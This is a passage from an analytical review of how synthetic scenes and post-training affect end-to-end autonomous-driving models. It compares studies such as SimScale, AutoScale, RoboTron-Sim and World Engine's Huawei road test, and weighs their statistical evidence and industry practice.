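For every candidate path in a scene, GTRS-Dense learns to predict the parts of the EPDMS score that a simulator calculated. It normally also learns to imitate one path. When Tian and colleagues left out the imitation in synthetic scenes, the navhard score rose by 0.8 points for the smaller network and 0.3 for the larger one. Each result appears to come from a single training run, so these differences are too small to establish an advantage. One table also lists the smaller network's score without imitation as 45.9, which would put it below the score with imitation, but the other tables and the abstract give 46.9.

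Both versions of GTRS-Dense learned from the reward, so comparing them shows only that computed paths added little benefit beyond the reward, not how a reward compares with imitation alone. LTF and DiffusionDrive, which used imitation alone, still gained more than 5 points each.

Human paths were more useful. When the team trained only on real recordings, removing imitation lowered the score from 38.3 to 37.6 for the smaller network and from 41.9 to 38.8 for the larger one.

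### How quickly the returns diminish

Several experiments in the same study used the reward to train GTRS-Dense on different numbers of synthetic scenes. Their results show roughly how the navhard score changes with the number of scenes.

| Synthetic scenes added | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| About 10,000 | 41.3 | 44.9 |
| About 20,000 | 42.9 | 46.3 |
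| 120,000 | 44.4 | 46.7 |
| 167,000 | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| 237,000 | 46.9 | 48.0 |

The first 20,000 scenes produced over half of the smaller network's total gain and almost three quarters of the larger one's. The next 217,000 produced the rest. Individual steps are noisy, but the returns clearly diminish.

How much a model can benefit also depends on its design. LTF's score peaked when it had about as many synthetic scenes as real ones, then began to fall as more were added, while DiffusionDrive's kept rising. Tian and colleagues think this is because the synthetic scenes contain many different paths for similar situations. If one path passes a parked van on the left and another on the right, a model that outputs a single path may average them and drive into the van, whereas DiffusionDrive can represent both.

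Recovery paths also stopped helping sooner than planner paths. They all lead back towards the route the human took, so further scenes from the same recording add little. Adding more of these scenes sometimes lowered scores, which the team attributes to accumulating rendering errors.

A separate test suggests that poor images do limited harm, at least in small numbers. The team normally discards scenes from badly reconstructed 3D models, but here it trained GTRS-Dense on up to about 20,000 of them. The model scored 0.1 to 1.6 points lower than with the same number of better scenes, but still at least 1.8 points higher than with real scenes alone.

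With more real recordings, it seems possible to generate more synthetic scenes that still improve the model. Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 to 100,000 real scenes, generating synthetic scenes in proportion to the size of each set. Adding the synthetic scenes raised the smaller network's navhard score by about 22% with the smallest set and by about the same with the largest.

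The benefit of a fixed number of synthetic scenes shrinks as the amount of real data grows. In *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 2,000 synthetic samples to each of two sets of Waymo recordings. With 8,000 real samples, the average distance from the human path fell by 15%, from 1.39 to 1.18 metres. With 28,000, it fell by 5%, from 1.09 to 1.04 metres. They point out that most of the test recordings show ordinary driving, which the larger real set already covers well. A test on rare scenarios might have shown a larger benefit.

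### Choosing scenes instead of adding them all

If most synthetic scenes add little, a developer can try to select the ones that help. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called AutoScale in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*. They had 85,000 real scenes from navtrain and 384,000 synthetic scenes from SimScale, and set aside 20,000 of the synthetic scenes to test the model between training rounds.

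A separate network first turns each scene into a list of numbers describing the road layout, the traffic and the ego vehicle's movement, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. The software sorts the scenes into 64 groups. It then trains a driving model on the real scenes alone, tests it, and ranks each candidate synthetic scene against each test scene with the formula

priority = (1 + predicted gain of the group) × (1 − model's score) × similarity

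If the model scores 0 in a roundabout, the roundabout's group has a predicted gain of 0.5, and a synthetic scene has a similarity of 0.9 to it, the scene's priority is (1 + 0.5) × (1 − 0) × 0.9, or 1.35. With a model score of 0.8, the priority would be only 0.27. The software adds the highest-ranked scenes to the real ones and trains a new model from scratch.

In the first round, the predicted gains are all zero because the software has no earlier mixture to compare. From the second round on, it fits a formula for how each group's share of the training data affects the scores, and shifts the mixture towards the groups with the largest predicted gains. The formula uses the logarithm of each share, so the predicted benefit of adding more data from a group shrinks as its share grows. Ruan and colleagues ran five rounds and measured the results on navhard.

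| Synthetic scenes added to 85,000 real ones | LTF | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 27.5 |
| 50,000 at random | – | 29.5 |
| 50,000 chosen by AutoScale | 31.5 | 32.4 |
| 100,000 chosen by AutoScale | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| All 237,000 with planner paths | 30.2 | 32.6 |

Adding 50,000 random scenes raised DiffusionDrive's score by 2.0 points, while adding 50,000 chosen scenes raised it by 4.9. The chosen scenes did about as well as a set almost five times as large. Two simpler selection methods, borrowed from language-model training and robotics, reached scores of 30.9 and 31.0, so even rough targeting seems to help.

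Returns diminished here too. The first 50,000 chosen scenes added 7.1 points for LTF and 4.9 for DiffusionDrive, while the second 50,000 added 1.8 and 1.1.

Ruan and colleagues say that adding all available synthetic scenes "often degrades performance" because many are redundant, contain errors or differ too much from real driving. Their own results support a weaker claim. LTF scored 3.1 points lower with all 237,000 planner scenes than with 100,000 selected ones, but still 5.8 points higher than with real scenes alone.

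The effect on rare failures is less consistent than the effect on the overall score. DiffusionDrive's collision score in navhard's second stage was 83.2 with 50,000 random scenes and 87.8 with 50,000 chosen ones, but only 83.4 with 100,000 chosen ones. LTF's collision score rose when its chosen set doubled, so DiffusionDrive's drop may be chance. Ruan and colleagues report no repeated runs on navhard, whose first stage has only 244 scenes, so a lead of a point or two could disappear in a second run.

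AutoScale also doesn't save computing overall. It needs a large pool of finished synthetic scenes to choose from, and it trained the driving model six times, once on real scenes and five times on mixtures. With 50,000 chosen scenes in each mixture, the six runs add up to 760,000 scenes, compared with 469,000 for a single run on all the real and synthetic scenes. A company that already retrains its model regularly could spread the rounds over its normal releases.

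### Simulated night, rain and turns

*RoboTron-Sim* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested targeting with images from CARLA, a simulator that draws its scenes with a game engine. The study combined 28,130 real samples from nuScenes with 47,553 simulated ones. An automated driver with perfect knowledge of the simulation supplied the paths to imitate.

The simulated set covers 13 kinds of dangerous event, including jaywalking pedestrians and sudden cut-ins, but the main results don't measure performance on those events. In the main results, hard driving means night, rain or turning. These conditions are common on real roads, though less so in nuScenes, where 12% of the samples are at night, 20% in rain and 11% in turns. In the simulated set, the shares are 41%, 52% and 54%.

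The team compared this set with general synthetic data that followed the mix of scenes in nuScenes. The supplement to *RoboTron-Sim* gives the average distance from the human path and the collision rate.

| Training data | Error, hard conditions | Collisions, hard conditions | Error, easy conditions | Collisions, easy conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes only | 1.29 m | 1.77% | 0.61 m | 0.56% |
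| With general synthetic data | 1.07 m | 1.74% | 0.52 m | 0.50% |
| With hard-case synthetic data | 0.67 m | 0.96% | 0.55 m | 0.54% |

General synthetic data barely changed the collision rate in hard conditions, while the hard-case data cut it by 46%. In easy conditions, the general data did slightly better. The result in hard conditions agrees with AutoScale's advantage over random selection. However, Xiao and colleagues don't give the size of the general set, so the two sets may differ in size as well as content.

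The gain depended on the model even more than it did with LTF and DiffusionDrive. RoboTron-Sim is a large multimodal language model adapted to the mixture. A text prompt states the city and whether the scene is real or simulated, and a small added network encodes where each camera sits on the car. Training VAD, an older camera-based model, on the same mixture reduced its error in hard conditions only from 0.88 to 0.87 metres. RoboTron-Sim's error before the synthetic data was added was 1.29 metres, so some of its improvement made up for a weakness that VAD didn't have.

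The supplement also allows a direct estimate of the equivalent-data factor. When trained on a quarter of the nuScenes samples and all of the simulated ones, the model had an average error of 0.67 metres and a collision rate of 0.64%, compared with 0.72 metres and 0.67% when trained on all of nuScenes and no simulated data. The simulated samples replaced about three quarters of the real ones, for a factor of roughly four. This estimate needs no extrapolation, unlike *World Engine*'s 10 or 14. But it took 47,553 simulated samples to replace about 21,000 real ones, and the estimate is for average performance in an open-loop test.

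That test is a weak measure of driving. Ego-MLP, a small network that receives the car's own recent motion but no camera images, has an average error of 0.35 metres and a collision rate of 0.37% on it. UniAD, which receives both images and the car's motion, has an error of 0.46 metres and the same collision rate. So a model can score well without detecting any pedestrians. Xiao and colleagues blocked this shortcut in the hard-condition tests by withholding the car's motion from RoboTron-Sim, but those tests are still open-loop.

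On NAVSIM, where Ego-MLP has a PDMS of only 65.6, the simulated data raised RoboTron-Sim's PDMS from 84.6 to 85.6. The gain is real if it holds up in repeated runs, but it is far smaller than the 46% reduction in collisions would lead readers to expect.

### Before or after pre-training?

These studies show that synthetic scenes can help without a separate post-training stage. We can't conclude that the stage is unnecessary, though, because SimScale and *World Engine* differ in their scenes, networks and tests.

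Some studies come closer to testing when to add synthetic data. Ge and colleagues mixed it into VAD's training and, in a separate experiment, fine-tuned a finished VAD model on 6,000 synthetic samples. The fine-tuning cut the model's rate of collisions with other vehicles from 7.55 to 3.43 in their simulator. But the two experiments are hard to compare directly, because the fine-tuning scenes contained more traffic than the mixed-in ones and the team scored each experiment with a different test.

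*Drive&Gen* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on a million synthetic videos and then on real ones. Its error five seconds ahead was 0.733, compared with 0.755 after the same number of steps on real videos alone. No run reversed the order or mixed the two, so the result supports using synthetic videos but doesn't show when in training to use them.

*ContinualDrive* (2026) also provides evidence that training on new data in stages can do harm. It fine-tuned planners on seven groups of data, either one after another or all mixed together. The mixed version had a higher closed-loop score in all four comparisons, by 0.08 to 0.50. However, none of the mixed versions beat the model it started from, and the two schedules differed in the number of updates. Both started from finished models, so this comparison doesn't test pre-training either. It does support *World Engine*'s practice of mixing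 ordinary recordings into post-training.

The effect of when synthetic scenes are added is hard to separate from the effect of which scenes are chosen, because developers need a trained model to find out where it fails. Post-training uses those failures to correct the same model. AutoScale uses them to choose scenes for the next model, which is trained from scratch, so the scenes are still targeted but there is no separate post-training stage. Its advantage over random selection suggests that choosing the right scenes matters in both approaches.

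A team could test this directly with *World Engine*'s materials. It could add the frames from the post-training set to half of navtrain and train a new network on everything at once, with the same reward and total number of updates. The rendered frames would have to leave the new network's image layers unchanged, because *World Engine* froze those layers during post-training. If the new model failed as rarely as the post-trained one, the separate stage would add nothing to safety. It could still be worth keeping, because updating a finished model takes much less time than training a new one.

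## Does the gain hold in production systems and on real roads?

World Engine's post-training also reduced failures in a commercial system, Huawei's Advanced Driving System (ADS), though by less than on nuPlan. In simulated tests, collisions fell by 13% to 46%, depending on the type. The road test covered only about 200 km, too short to show whether the model also became safer in real traffic.

### Post-training a model with 80,000 hours of driving behind it

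More than a million cars use Huawei's ADS, according to *World Engine*. The study used a development version, in which one network turns sensor data into a path and a light control module steers the car along it. The base model learned from over 80,000 hours of driving in more than 100 cities, recorded by Huawei's test fleets and its customers' cars. That is at least 1,000 times as much driving data as the nuPlan base model had.

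The team generated scenes the same way as on nuPlan, then trained the model on 1 million generated clips mixed with 5 million clips of ordinary driving. If the ordinary clips last 25 seconds, like those used in pre-training, they total about 35,000 hours.

Pre-training took 40,000 processor-hours on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and post-training took another 15,000. Post-training therefore took 38% as much processor time as pre-training, compared with 6% on nuPlan.

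### Fewer simulated collisions

The simulated tests ran on the car's onboard computer, which received rendered sensor data and controlled a simulated vehicle. Each case lasted about 20 seconds, five times as long as an episode in the nuPlan test. Together, they covered roughly 3,000 km of eventful driving.

*World Engine* gives the reductions as percentages, without the number of failures before or after post-training. A 45.5% reduction could mean a drop from 11 collisions to 6, which might be luck, or from 110 to 60, which would be convincing. The last column below shows an estimate of how many failures the base model must have had for the reduction to be unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate treats the two models' counts as independent.

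| Test cases | Type of failure | Reduction | Base-model failures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 643 rare cut-ins | Cut-in collisions | 45.5% | About 30 |
| 643 rare cut-ins | Time-to-collision events (near misses) | 13.4% | About 400 |
| 1,206 rare interactions | Collisions at intersections | 24.1% | About 120 |
| 1,206 rare interactions | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | 15.8% | About 280 |
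| 10,986 common cases | Collisions with moving objects | 13.2% | About 410 |
| 10,986 common cases | Collisions with static objects | 20.0% | About 170 |

Thirty collisions in 643 difficult cut-ins is plausible. But 280 collisions with pedestrians and cyclists would mean the base model hit someone in almost a quarter of the rare interactions, which seems high for a strong model. Smaller counts could be enough if both models drove the same cases, as they presumably did. All six measures also improved, which makes it less likely that chance produced the whole pattern.

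Cut-in collisions fell most, which makes sense because the intent attacks in post-training send other cars into the ego vehicle's path. Among rare-case collisions, those with pedestrians and cyclists fell least, and the behaviour world model also simulates these road users less accurately. Near misses in cut-ins fell by only 13.4%, so the post-trained model still came dangerously close to other cars almost as often as before.

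In the *World Engine* paper, the 45.5% reduction in simulated collision rate applies only to cut-ins, although the project page presents it as a general reduction. It also can't be converted directly into a reduction in road crashes. If cut-ins caused a tenth of the base model's crashes, preventing 45.5% of cut-in crashes would lower the total by less than 5%.

### What Huawei's test leaves out

None of the six measures covers progress or unnecessary braking. *World Engine* takes the drop in common-case collisions as evidence that ordinary driving didn't suffer, but a car that drove more slowly would probably also have fewer collisions, and the post-trained nuPlan model seems to have become somewhat more cautious.

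The common cases also used rendered sensor data. The base model learned from real recordings, while a sixth of the post-training clips were generated. So part of the improvement, including in common cases, might come from the model adapting to rendered images. *World Engine* doesn't say whether Huawei's test platform uses the same renderer that was used in post-training.

No control run used the 5 million ordinary clips and the reward without the generated scenes. Such a run would show how much of the gain came from the synthetic edge cases and how much from further training.

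The team also didn't compare post-training with a larger pre-training run. If training time grows in proportion to the data, 15,000 processor-hours would be enough to train on another 30,000 hours of driving. With the exponent of 0.3 from the earlier scaling example, going from 80,000 to 110,000 hours would remove about 9% of the error above the floor. All six reductions are larger than that, so post-training may have been the better use of processor time, provided that collisions fall about as fast as average error and that the 15,000 hours include the time spent generating the scenes. *World Engine* doesn't specify what those hours include.

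Six of the paper's authors work at Huawei, including one of the two corresponding authors, and other Huawei employees helped with the experiments. The results may still be right, but outsiders can't check them the way they can check the nuPlan experiment, for which the team released code and data.

### Two hundred kilometres in Shanghai

For the road test, the team installed the models in an AITO M9, a production car that uses Huawei's system. The car drove a 65 km route of urban motorways and elevated roads twice by day, and a 70 km route of town and residential roads once at night. The post-trained model completed all three runs without the human driver having to take over, while the base model needed one intervention.

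The intervention happened when a driver in the next lane, apparently unaware of the test car, started to merge in front of it. The base model didn't react and even tried to accelerate, so the other driver had to abandon the lane change. In a similar situation, the post-trained model adjusted its speed early and passed safely. But the two encounters were different, so the base model might have handled the second one too.

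After 200 km without an intervention, the post-trained model could still need one every 67 km, at 95% confidence. This follows from the rule of three, which says that after *d* kilometres without an event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*d*. If interventions occur independently at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of having none in *d* kilometres is e^(−λ*d*), which falls to 5% when λ*d* is about 3.

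The base model's single intervention is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 36 km to one every 7,900 km. Over equal distances, a single intervention would have a 50% chance of happening to the base model if the two models were equally safe, and a 100% chance if post-training had eliminated interventions. The result therefore at most doubles the odds that post-training reduced interventions rather than made no difference.

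*World Engine* is right that one dangerous intervention in 200 km is too many for a car without an attentive driver. The road test shows that the post-trained model can drive 200 km in real traffic without an obvious new problem, but *World Engine* goes much too far in concluding from it that the safety gains in simulation transfer to real roads.

A company of Huawei's size could afford a convincing test of whether post-training reduces interventions. Suppose the base model really needs one intervention every 200 km and post-training lowers the rate by 45.5%. Each model would have to drive about 9,200 km for the test to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement at 95% confidence. A hundred cars averaging 40 km/h could cover that distance in less than three hours. Confirming a 15.8% reduction would take about 91,000 km per model, or roughly a day with the same fleet.

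### How much driving do rarer failures require?

Crashes are much rarer than interventions. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their formula for a test without failures is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

where *n* is the number of miles, *C* is the confidence level and *R* is the probability of completing a mile without a failure. For rare failures at 95% confidence, it gives almost exactly the rule of three. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a car is no worse would take 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles without a death.

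| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

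A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The first row is a best case because it assumes no failures during the test, and real cars will have some. Testing also takes longer as the cars improve, because failures become rarer.

Developers can use the same method to compare a base model with its post-trained version. If the base model crashed as often as human drivers and post-training prevented 45.5% of the crashes, each model would have to drive about 24 million miles to demonstrate the difference. Kalra and Paddock's 100-car fleet would need just over a year per model. Developers can't wait that long for every update, so simulation will probably have to provide most of the evidence on rare crashes.

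Accelerated testing can get more information from each mile. Michigan Engineering (2023) describes a method that removes long stretches where other road users behave as expected and keeps the dangerous moments. To estimate a crash rate for ordinary roads from the results, developers also need to know how often each kind of dangerous moment occurs. Huawei's simulated cases also concentrate on dangerous moments, but *World Engine* doesn't give those frequencies.

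*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that miles driven are not the only evidence. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so road driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence they already have. The point is fair, but Huawei's 200 km road test still adds almost nothing to the case for the post-trained model, which rests mostly on simulation.

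### Does a stronger base model gain less?

A stronger base model leaves fewer failures to correct. On nuPlan, the search flagged about a tenth of the training scenes. *World Engine* describes the share in Huawei's recordings as "substantially smaller" but gives no figure. Huawei's 10 million clips may still provide plenty of scenes to work with. If the search flagged only one clip in a thousand, it would find 10,000 scenes, almost twice as many as on nuPlan.

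Post-training reduced collisions by 16% to 46% in Huawei's rare cases and removed 58% of rare-scene failures on nuPlan. The smaller reduction in Huawei's cases may mean that the gain shrinks as base models improve, but the two tests also differ in length, types of scene and definition of failure, any of which could explain the gap. To find out, a team would have to post-train several base models with different amounts of pre-training data and run them all on the same test.

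Even if the percentage reduction stayed the same, it would prevent fewer failures in a system that already fails less often. Halving a failure rate of 26% prevents 13 failures in 100 rare scenes, while halving a rate of 2% prevents one. That smaller reduction may still matter a great deal when a million cars use the system.

Matching even the smaller gains through pre-training would also take a lot more driving. Suppose collisions fall in proportion to D^(−0.3), where D is the amount of pre-training data, with no floor. Matching the 15.8% reduction would then take 1.8 times as much data, or about 62,000 more hours. Matching the 45.5% reduction would take 7.6 times as much, or about 525,000 more hours, which is more than Waymo used in its entire scaling study. With an exponent of 0.2, the factors would be 2.4 and 21. These figures are only illustrative, because researchers measured such exponents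 on average position errors, not collisions. Still, they suggest that post-training can be valuable to a company that already has a large fleet.

### Can developers keep repeating it?

A production system needs regular corrections, because each update leaves some failures unfixed and may create others. Further rounds of post-training tended to make *World Engine*'s small nuPlan model unstable. The Huawei results come from a single round, so they don't show whether a production model would be more stable.

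*World Engine* describes a deployment process in which developers monitor safety and return to the previous version if performance drops. In their experiments with hidden pedestrians, Luo and colleagues similarly discarded updates that did worse on a separate set of scenes. Such checks keep bad updates out of customers' cars, but they don't fix the failures that prompted those updates.

Developers could also save the generated scenes from each round and add them to the next model's main training run, as AutoScale does with its selected scenes. This would avoid applying one correction after another to the same model, but it would require training a new model each time.

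### What developers say and do in 2026

Huawei has measured the effects of post-training, while Waymo and NVIDIA have published measurements of the effects of more training data or computing power. No known study by a developer directly compares the two approaches in a production system. Companies' own pages mostly explain their methods and the reasons for them, which helps to show where the industry is investing but not how well the methods work.

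Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, argues most explicitly against relying on scale alone. Its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) calls more data "necessary, but not sufficient". The company receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, so a shortage of recordings doesn't explain its position.

In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give the mathematical argument behind it. They assume that a model's loss, the error that training minimises, falls in proportion to D^(−0.1), where D is the amount of training data. Cutting the loss from one in a hundred to one in a million would then take 10⁴⁰ times as much data. The result depends heavily on the exponent. Zheng and colleagues measured 0.188 for imitation of human driving, which would lower the factor to about 10²¹, still an impossible amount. The argument also treats the loss as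 a rate of dangerous failures, and the two may not fall together.

Their other objection is that ordinary training minimises the average loss. If a model always fails to recognise a fallen motorcyclist, but this scene makes up one in a million examples, correcting the failure barely changes the average. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose "scenario boosting", which instead minimises

maxₛ E[loss on variations of scenario *s*]

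The maximum selects the type of scene where the model does worst, and the average over variations, written E, prevents one mislabelled image from dominating. However, the formula doesn't account for how often each scenario occurs, so taken literally, it would give a scene that happens once in a billion hours the same priority as an equally difficult one that happens every thousand hours.

Mobileye uses a tool called Meteor to examine its driving model's failures. Meteor proposes an explanation in words, such as a pedestrian whose legs are hidden, and searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes. If the model also does badly on those, Meteor selects examples for training. If there are too few real examples, a second tool, Genario, generates synthetic ones with varied weather, lighting and objects on the road.

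Mobileye therefore looks for real rare scenes before it generates new ones. Many of its examples are failures to recognise something, while the post-training in *World Engine*'s nuPlan experiment adjusted only the planning layers, so the two methods could complement each other. But Mobileye does not report failure rates before and after training with these tools, so their effect is unknown.

NVIDIA has released AlpaGym, software for applying reinforcement learning to a model as it drives in the AlpaSim simulator. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* claims that this exposes compounding errors and edge-case failures that fixed datasets miss. The full public set contains roughly 1,000 rebuilt scenes, based on its total size of about 1.5 terabytes and 1.5 gigabytes per scene. NVIDIA advises developers to extend its simple reward with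 terms for the failures they observe, and to test the result on separate scenes of their own.

The software's code page, *AlpaGym*, describes it as "in early but active development" and lists support for one model, the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA also still includes real recordings in its platform. Its *LLM Info*, updated in August 2026, lists a collection of driving datasets alongside AlpaGym and AlpaSim.

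General Motors' *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* (March 2026) also emphasises simulation. It describes combining large-scale simulation with reinforcement learning and foundation models to prepare for events such as a mattress on the road or a power cut that disables traffic lights. At the speed in the title, a simulator would get through 80,000 hours of driving in about an hour and a half. This speed indicates how much practice a model can get, but the safety benefit depends on what happens in the simulated hours.

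Waymo, whose scaling study is the strongest published case for scale, also generates rare scenes. *What happens when Waymo runs into a tornado?* (Hawkins, The Verge) reports that the company uses Google's Genie model to simulate edge cases, including a tornado and an elephant. Developers can use such scenes for testing as well as training, so Waymo's use of them isn't by itself evidence for post-training on them.

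Tesla is the best-known example of a company that relies on its fleet. *World Engine* cites the company's 2022 AI Day presentation as an example of a "data engine": when cars make mistakes on the road, Tesla collects and relabels similar recordings before the next round of training. This is more selective than adding ordinary driving data, because Tesla searches its fleet for real examples of what the model gets wrong. For failures that happen often enough across millions of cars, this could remove much of the need for synthetic scenes. However, the presentation is too old to establish Tesla's position in 2026.
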